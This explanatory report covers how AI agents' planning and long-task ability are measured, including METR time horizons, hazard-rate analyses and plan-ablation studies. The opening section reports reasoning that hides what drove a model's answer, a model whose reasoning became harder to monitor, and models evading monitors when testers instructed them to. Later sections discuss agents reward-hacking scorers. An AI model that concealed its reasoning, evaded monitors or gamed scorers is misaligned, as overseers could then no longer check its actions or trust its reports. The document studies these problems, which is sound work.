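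In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether chains of thought mention what influenced a model's answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. Some hints were remarks from the user, and others were answers hidden in the question's accompanying data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. These are old models and the test is narrow, but someone relying on the reasoning text would usually have missed why the answer changed.

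Maar and colleagues see a form of planning in this kind of failure. They cite an earlier experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models steered toward a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it. The model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasoning that led up to it. On this view, the model did plan, but its reasoning text misrepresents how it reached the answer.

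In the model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well an observer can work out what a model is doing from its chain of thought. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths. OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors when testers instructed them to.

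Astra may plan as much as its predecessors or more. The decline makes its reasoning text weaker evidence for or against this. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation without written reasoning. Safety experts worried mainly about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all.

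### What happens when someone changes the plan

An agent's to-do list may match its actions because the list guided them, or because the agent would have taken the same steps anyway. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that an agent can also succeed through memorization or chance, so finishing the task doesn't show that the agent used the list. The list is good evidence of planning only if changing it changes what the agent does.

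*From Plan to Action* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The researchers gave coding agents a standard plan for fixing software problems, which included reproducing the problem first and validating the repair afterwards. Agents given no plan still went through many of the same phases, so a match between the plan and the actions of an agent that had it would have been poor evidence that the agent was following it.

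The researchers then removed one phase from the plan at a time. Two of the models reproduced the problem less consistently with a plan that omitted the reproduction phase than with no plan at all, so the written plan clearly affected their actions. Removing a phase lowered some models' success rates, but agents working from shortened plans also fixed some problems they had previously failed to fix.

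However, the researchers gave the agents these plans as instructions. Models are trained to follow instructions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about lists that agents write for themselves.

*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studies a plan that an agent writes for itself. The agent writes this multi-step plan before its second action, and the plan stays in the text for the rest of the run. The researchers then replay the run without the exchange that contains the plan and compare the model's activations at later steps with those from the original run. A difference would show that removing the exchange affected the model's internal activity. But the replay repeats the original actions and discards the model's new output, so it can't show whether the agent would have acted differently.

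The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the plan. Removing the exchange shortens the text, and the agent's later reasoning, which stays in, may repeat parts of the plan. The paper recommends controls that replace the plan with filler of the same length or with a shuffled plan.

A stronger test would let the agent continue freely from the same point several times, once with its list intact, once with a step deleted or altered, and once with the list replaced by irrelevant text of the same length. If the agent skipped the deleted step but did not skip it when given the irrelevant text, the list would have been guiding it. If it carried out the deleted step anyway, the list might have had no effect on its actions, or the agent might have worked out again from the goal that the step was necessary. Either way, the agent could still have planned, even though it didn't need the list.

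## Task length measured in human working time

Most work cannot be measured in moves, as a puzzle can. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It reports each agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write code in one go where a person would work in stages. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 12 hours, while another agent could run all day and fail at a task that takes a person 20 minutes.

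METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It had noticed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual steps, and it found that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

### How METR arrives at a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The suite it adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest take people about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

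A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a task typically gets about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so times of 2 and 8 hours would give a task length of 4 hours.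 For the 29% of tasks without valid times, METR uses an expert's figure.

Next, METR tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a harness and fixes faults that cause spurious failures. It then runs the agent six independent times on every task in the main set. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and human reviewers decide whether to change the scores of those runs.

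Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number β is how much the log odds fall each time task length doubles, and α sets the overall level of the curve. METR chooses the α and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures. It gives each family of related tasks a weight equal to the square root of its size, so 16 variations on one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

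The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log odds of success are zero, which is t = 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the log odds are ln 4, or 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.386/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's approximate estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so the two horizons are log₂(720/70) = 3.36 doublings apart. This gives β = 1.386/3.36 = 0.412.

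An 8-hour task is 0.585 doublings shorter than a 12-hour one, so its log odds of success are 0.585 × 0.412 = 0.241, or a 56% chance. A 48-hour task is two doublings longer, so its log odds are −0.825, or a 30% chance.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
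| 48 hours | 30% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since no task in the suite is that long.

The curve of success rate against task length is shallow. Near its middle, a change of ten percentage points in the success rate corresponds to a doubling or halving of task length. A modest improvement in an agent's score, or a modest scoring error, can therefore produce a large change in its measured time horizon.

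### From minutes to hours

The table lists some of METR's estimates on the current suite. The estimates up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 release of the suite, and those for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min |
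| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping: it repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data, refits the curve each time and measures how much the estimate varies. Neighbouring intervals overlap a good deal, but the models may still be distinguishable, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and all the models face largely the same ones.

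METR estimates the rate of growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' time horizons, plotted against release date. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year and the task suite.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, current suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
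| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons that double every 196 days grow 3.6-fold in a year, while those that double every 89 days grow about 17-fold. The 2024 figure is based on fewer models, covers less than two years and includes no models after Opus 4.5.

METR considers exponential growth a much better description of the models released between 2019 and March 2025 than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. Jonas Moss, in a 2026 critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that METR's data are not enough to distinguish between the possible trajectories. The observed growth is strong evidence that agents have improved rapidly on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about future growth.

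In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the leading 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be less than 40 hours. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

But she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite was nearly saturated. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

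When METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. It had already concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* that it must build much longer tasks. These are expensive to prepare because four human attempts at a 30-hour task could take 120 hours of skilled work, and some may fail.

In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development (R&D) are also getting harder to measure. The update covers tests of publicly available models.

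Some forecasters use other scores to estimate horizons beyond the suite's limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and among the models METR tested, an increase of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd uses Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. This estimate predicts how the models would score on tasks like METR's, assuming the relationship between the index and the horizon still holds.

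### How scoring and software change the result

The same model's estimated horizon can change considerably when METR revises its task suite. For the current suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes steepened the trend, so the doubling times since 2023 are shorter on the new suite. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

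The harness and other test software can also affect the measured horizon. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both its former system, Vivaria, and its replacement, Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while o3's was 94 and 78. METR found statistically significant differences in task scores for o3 and GPT-4o. Both did better with Vivaria, probably because they were sensitive to how it prompted them. METR attributes most of the revision between suites to the tasks and random variation, and relatively little of it to the software.

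How testers score reward hacking can matter even more. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a 12-hour task. It succeeds legitimately twice, fails twice and satisfies the scorer by a trick twice. Its success rate is 33% if the tricks count as failures, 50% if the tester discards those runs, and 67% if they count as successes. If the odds of success shifted by the same factor at every task length and the curve kept the slope from the worked example, the three methods would give 50% horizons of about 4, 12 and 38 hours.

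The best way to score runs in which an agent tricks the scorer depends on the purpose of the measurement. Counting them as failures suits someone who wants to know whether the agent can be trusted with the job. It can underestimate the agent's ability, though, because an agent that found a shortcut might have done the task properly if the shortcut had not been there. Discarding the runs avoids a decision about each trick, but it biases the result if agents cheat mainly on tasks they can't otherwise do. Counting them as successes measures the agent's ability to satisfy the scorer.

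Curve fitting can also introduce error. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when a program fits a curve. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR research note by Alexander Barry, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The values in the table up to Opus 4.5 predate the correction. Barry also found that giving every agent the same slope, β, and varying only α predicted held-out results better than METR's original approach of fitting a separate slope for each agent.

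A 20% correction is small compared with Opus 4.6's interval, whose upper end is twelve times its lower end. It is also small compared with the growth in task length from 3.5 minutes to several hours, which none of these choices could have produced.

### Few long tasks and estimated human times

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. The other 26 times are estimates. The horizons of the newest models therefore depend most on the tasks with the least human data.

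METR acknowledges this and describes its intervals as very wide. It has increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But bootstrapping doesn't account for errors in the human times, because it draws from the same recorded values each time. If experts had judged all the long tasks to take twice as long as they really do, the newest horizons would be roughly twice as long as they should be, and the interval would not reflect that error.

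The raw results avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the fitted curve. Cotra reports that METR's data included 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Even if the estimated times were off by a fair amount, this is good evidence that the model could sometimes finish long, well-specified tasks without help but was unreliable on most of them.

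### Success half the time

A 50% success rate is far too low for most practical purposes, and an agent that fails may also cause damage. On the curve in the worked example, the agent has a 90% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 18 minutes, a 95% chance on tasks that take about 5 minutes, and a 99% chance on tasks that take 19 seconds.

Requiring a higher success rate can also change which models appear to have improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record on the old suite with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

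METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. A single broken task could then change the result, since a 99% threshold allows only one failure in a hundred. METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates.

The 50% horizon is a good way to compare models because the data are most informative where agents both succeed and fail. That does not make a 50% success rate acceptable for unsupervised work. The 80% horizon is shorter, and growing at a similar rate does not close the gap. If both horizons double every four months and the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, it stays about 13 months behind.

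A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that an agent has an even chance on each task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the others. METR's results for GPT-5 fall in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian find the same tendency across 26 models. If a model's repeated runs on a task were independent and succeeded at the rate the curve predicts, they would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%. Very easy and very hard tasks raise both percentages, but the gap between the percentages shows that human time leaves out much of what determines success.

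For someone deciding what to give an agent, its record of success on one kind of task is a better guide than its time horizon, which averages over tasks the agent can do dependably and tasks it can't do at all. If the agent fails a task, a retry is less likely to succeed than the 50% figure suggests. However, Opus 4.6 solved ten of its 19 longest tasks sometimes but not reliably, so a past success on one of those ten is weak assurance that it will succeed again.

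### Clean tasks and hired testers

Nguyen and Fithian list several earlier critiques of time horizons, including Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (2026). Many critics question whether the tasks represent real work and whether human time is a sound and consistent measure of them.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goals change during the work, and colleagues disagree about whether the result is good. An agent that does well on METR's tasks has not had to deal with any of this.

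METR accepts most of the point. It says an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Companies' data on their own research work are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of its two-to-four-hour tasks in October, and Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and 9 minutes for Google's.

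Most of the people METR times attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which might make them faster than typical professionals, but they come to each task without knowing the project. METR advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in 2 hours. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast.

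Each task gets only about four attempts, some of them unsuccessful, so one slow or lucky person can noticeably change its recorded length. METR also averages only the successful attempts, leaving out the hours of people who gave up, so a difficult task's recorded length may reflect only the one or two people who solved it quickly.

Random errors of this kind partly cancel out over 228 tasks, but consistent errors remain, and they affect a model's horizon more than the growth rate. If METR's testers took three times as long as experienced staff on every task, every horizon would be three times too long by the staff's standard, but the doubling time would not change. It would change if that ratio grew with task length, which is quite possible, since familiarity with a project probably saves proportionally more time on a long job than on a quick fix.

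In fields other than software, METR reports similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success, one by METR on understanding videos and one by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of job tasks. An agent's 12-hour horizon on software tasks therefore gives no particular reason to expect that it could do a 12-hour job in a field such as event planning.

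### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, f, which all the models share:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The curve f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The curve never falls, so a longer task never counts as easier on average. In a fuller version of the analysis, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each task's difficulty from all the models' results on it, which let them see how widely difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

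Human working time predicts a task's difficulty for models well across the whole suite, but difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long may be only slightly harder for a model. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

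To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each version to four groups and used it to predict the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. On all 12 accuracy measures, the flexible versions did better on average than a straight-line version with a shared slope.

Much of the improvement comes from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the criticism hardly affects the recent values. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth.

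Each model's α estimates its general ability on the suite, with no reference to hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, these ability scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a sound record of rising ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Converting ability into hours will become harder as tasks get longer. The relationship between the two is roughly straight above 30 minutes, but this is based on tasks of up to 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should continue. If there were a second flat stretch, for example from two days to two weeks, a small rise in ability would greatly lengthen the time horizon, while a steep stretch would make progress appear to stall even if ability kept rising.

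Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that AI capability has no scale on which every step is an equal improvement, as each degree Celsius is an equal increase in temperature. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall need such a scale. If he is right, a doubling time describes which of METR's tasks agents can finish, but nobody can convert it into a rate of growth in capability itself. It would still help predict how soon agents might manage longer software tasks of the same kind.

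Human time is an imperfect measure of planning because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in how many dependent decisions they contain. One task may take a person ten hours because each decision depends on the results of earlier ones, and another because it requires a lot of code. Agents write code very quickly, so the second task could be much easier for them and require little planning. METR's rule against divisible tasks excludes only the most obvious cases.

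## Long chains of dependent steps and where runs fail

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failed step ruins the task, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000.

Recovery improves these odds a great deal. Suppose an agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps, and notices and repairs a fraction r of those errors in time. Its chance of completing n steps is then:

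P = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and corrects nine in ten of those errors, it leaves one lasting error per 1,000 steps on average, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%.

| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

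An agent that leaves a tenth as many errors uncorrected per step can complete chains about ten times as long at the same success rate. It can do this by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which it did.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In practice, one mistake can make the next more likely, and repairs take extra steps that can also go wrong. An agent's chance of catching an error also depends on whether the error leaves a visible sign. The missing Excel library in the earlier example produced an error message. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe a database agent that forgets to exclude deleted records from an early table. Nothing crashes, but every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals come out too high.

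Rereading its own work may not help the agent much in such a case. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, cite evidence that models' attempts to correct themselves do not reliably improve their reasoning without outside information, such as a test result.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to METR's timed tasks. He replaced steps with minutes of human working time and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines with task length t as radioactive atoms decay:

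S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, because the chance of completing three stretches in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, is 0.8³, or about 51%. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

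Ord thought that if a constant risk of failure fit the data well, it would be indirect evidence that a long task is a series of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. It would also mean that an agent is equally likely to fail in the next minute however far it has come, which would be surprising for a system that reasons about what it has learned along the way.

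The best agent in the data at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to 0.322 given the noise. Ord judged that his curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted about as well overall as METR's, which has two, but he did not run a formal comparison.

Human success rates fell more slowly than the curve predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord gives his model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4% and the mismatch is larger than he says. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the human data may mix strong and weak workers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

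### Smaller ratios in newer models

Ord's prediction fits some newer models badly. Based on the figures in The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon on METR's older suite was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times its 50% horizon. A constant hazard rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 0.1.

An obvious explanation is that agents fail mostly near the start and become safer as they go on. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how the risk of failure changes over time:

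S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The number λ sets the timescale. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls with time, and if κ is above 1, it rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because the results for every model pointed to a declining one. The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The Weibull column uses κ = 0.6, which Ord considers typical of the models.

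| | Constant rate | Weibull | METR's type of curve, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The data do not show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven language models better, and METR's logistic curve fitted another seven better. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's, and concludes that horizons at this level are very uncertain. He had expected a lower κ for Opus 4.5 because of its unusually small ratio, and was puzzled that it was close to other models'.

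Some of the drop in the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon may come from curve fitting. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower and push the two horizons apart. In the METR note on modelling assumptions, Barry changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its scores had only improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. This raised the ratio from about a tenth to more than a fifth.

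Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though he stresses that both figures are very uncertain. The small ratios are therefore poor evidence that agents have become steadier during a task.

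### What a success curve can't show

Even a perfectly measured curve of success rate against task length would not show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, because the curve compares different tasks rather than following one from beginning to end. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours, with constant risk within each task. The agent's overall success rate would fall from 100% to 47% as task length increased to an hour, then only to 44% at two hours. The risk would seem to drop after the first hour only because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier kind of task.

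Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that whenever the 80% horizon on a logistic curve like METR's is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or one with rising hazard rates, could have produced the whole curve. The curves for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both meet this condition, so they can't show whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays the same during a task.

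Zhao proposes solving this by looking at repeated runs. If the hazard rate within each task is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of work. If both runs succeed more often than this, the hazard rate rises with length, and if less often, it falls.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. For all five leading models in the older data, the 95% intervals pointed to a rising hazard rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría in which the 50% horizon for succeeding on all four of four attempts was on average about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon,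 depending on the suite. Constant hazard rates would have made it four times shorter.

The result is less secure for METR's current suite. The basic analysis suggested a rising hazard rate for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which nobody can check from these data. The paper is a single-author preprint. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results.

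A rising rate may mean either that errors compound within a task or that long tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests. To separate these explanations, Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths. There is no good evidence yet that agents become more dependable as they get further into a task, and Hamilton's result should not reassure anyone planning a long unsupervised run.

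### Making tasks longer on purpose

Wang and colleagues come closer to such an experiment with a benchmark called HORIZON. They define a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions don't make a short task look long. Finding and buying headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight.

The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. For work on an operating system or a database, they added steps the agent could not skip, such as checking permissions. For websites and a simulated pair of robot arms, they joined several short tasks into one. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, on more than 700 tasks and collected over 3,100 trajectories.

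In all four settings, success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites and later in the operating system and database tasks. The robot tasks gave these results:

| Length of robot task | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

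Each figure is an average over three runs, and the percentages are consistent with only 27 attempts per cell, but the drop is too large to be chance. It is also larger than compounding failures on each part alone would produce. If GPT-5-mini had a 92.6% chance of completing each part of a task, its success rate would take almost 12 parts to fall to 40.7%. The experiment added far fewer parts, so joining them must have created difficulties that the separate parts didn't have. For instance, an agent stacking blocks has to clear the space beneath the stack first and avoid knocking over what it has already built.

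The robot agent also had no chance to recover from mistakes. It received the positions of the objects and wrote a complete list of movements, which the simulator then carried out with no further input from the agent. This makes the robot test a fairly direct measure of planning ahead, and both models did badly on all but the shortest tasks.

Shojaee and colleagues gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and asked them only to carry it out. The models still failed, and with eight disks their first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. If half of all attempts had gone wrong by that point, with a constant error rate per move, the models would have made 98.3% of moves correctly and finished the puzzle about 1% of the time. Failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence that a model planned badly, since a model with an accurate plan can also fail by making occasional mistakes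 in carrying it out.

The HORIZON results for websites need more caution. Wang and colleagues started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a trial run. The model probably solved some of them by luck, so its score would have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

Joining tasks together also produces a different kind of long task from METR's. One of the web agents had to find out what customers thought of a brush, then the total of a cancelled order, then the total of a pending one. None of these depends on the others, and METR would count them as three short tasks. Failing at them shows that an agent has trouble keeping track of several requests, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent can complete long chains in which each step depends on the last.

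### Sorting failures into kinds

To find out why runs failed, Wang and colleagues drew up seven categories of failure, based on earlier studies and on a method engineers use to list the ways a product or process can fail. A run can belong to more than one. They consider three of the seven to apply mainly to long tasks.

| Category | Example | Mainly in long tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked. | No |
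| Instruction | An agent puts a block in the matching bowl when the instruction was to use the mismatching one. | No |
| False assumption | An agent writes database queries that use a column it has never checked for. | No |
| Planning error | An agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data. | No |
| Catastrophic forgetting | An agent filters a shop for new items, then much later puts a renewed one in the basket. | Yes |
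| History error accumulation | An agent repeats a click that has already failed, over and over. | Yes |
| Memory limitation | An agent scrolls down a list until the earlier entries no longer fit in the text it can take in. | Yes |

In catastrophic forgetting, the model stops acting on an instruction that is still in the text available to it. A larger memory would not help with this, but it would help with a memory limitation, where the information is gone.

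Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs, and a language model then labelled failures on a larger scale. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two experts reached 0.61, and the language model reached 0.84 with one human annotator. If chance alone would produce agreement on 20% of runs, these values would correspond to about 69% and 87% agreement.

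The higher figure shows that the language model labelled runs much as one expert did, not that its labels are more reliable than the experts'. Another expert would probably have disputed many of those labels. With 40 runs and seven categories, each category has fewer than six runs on average, so the agreement figures could hide large differences between categories.

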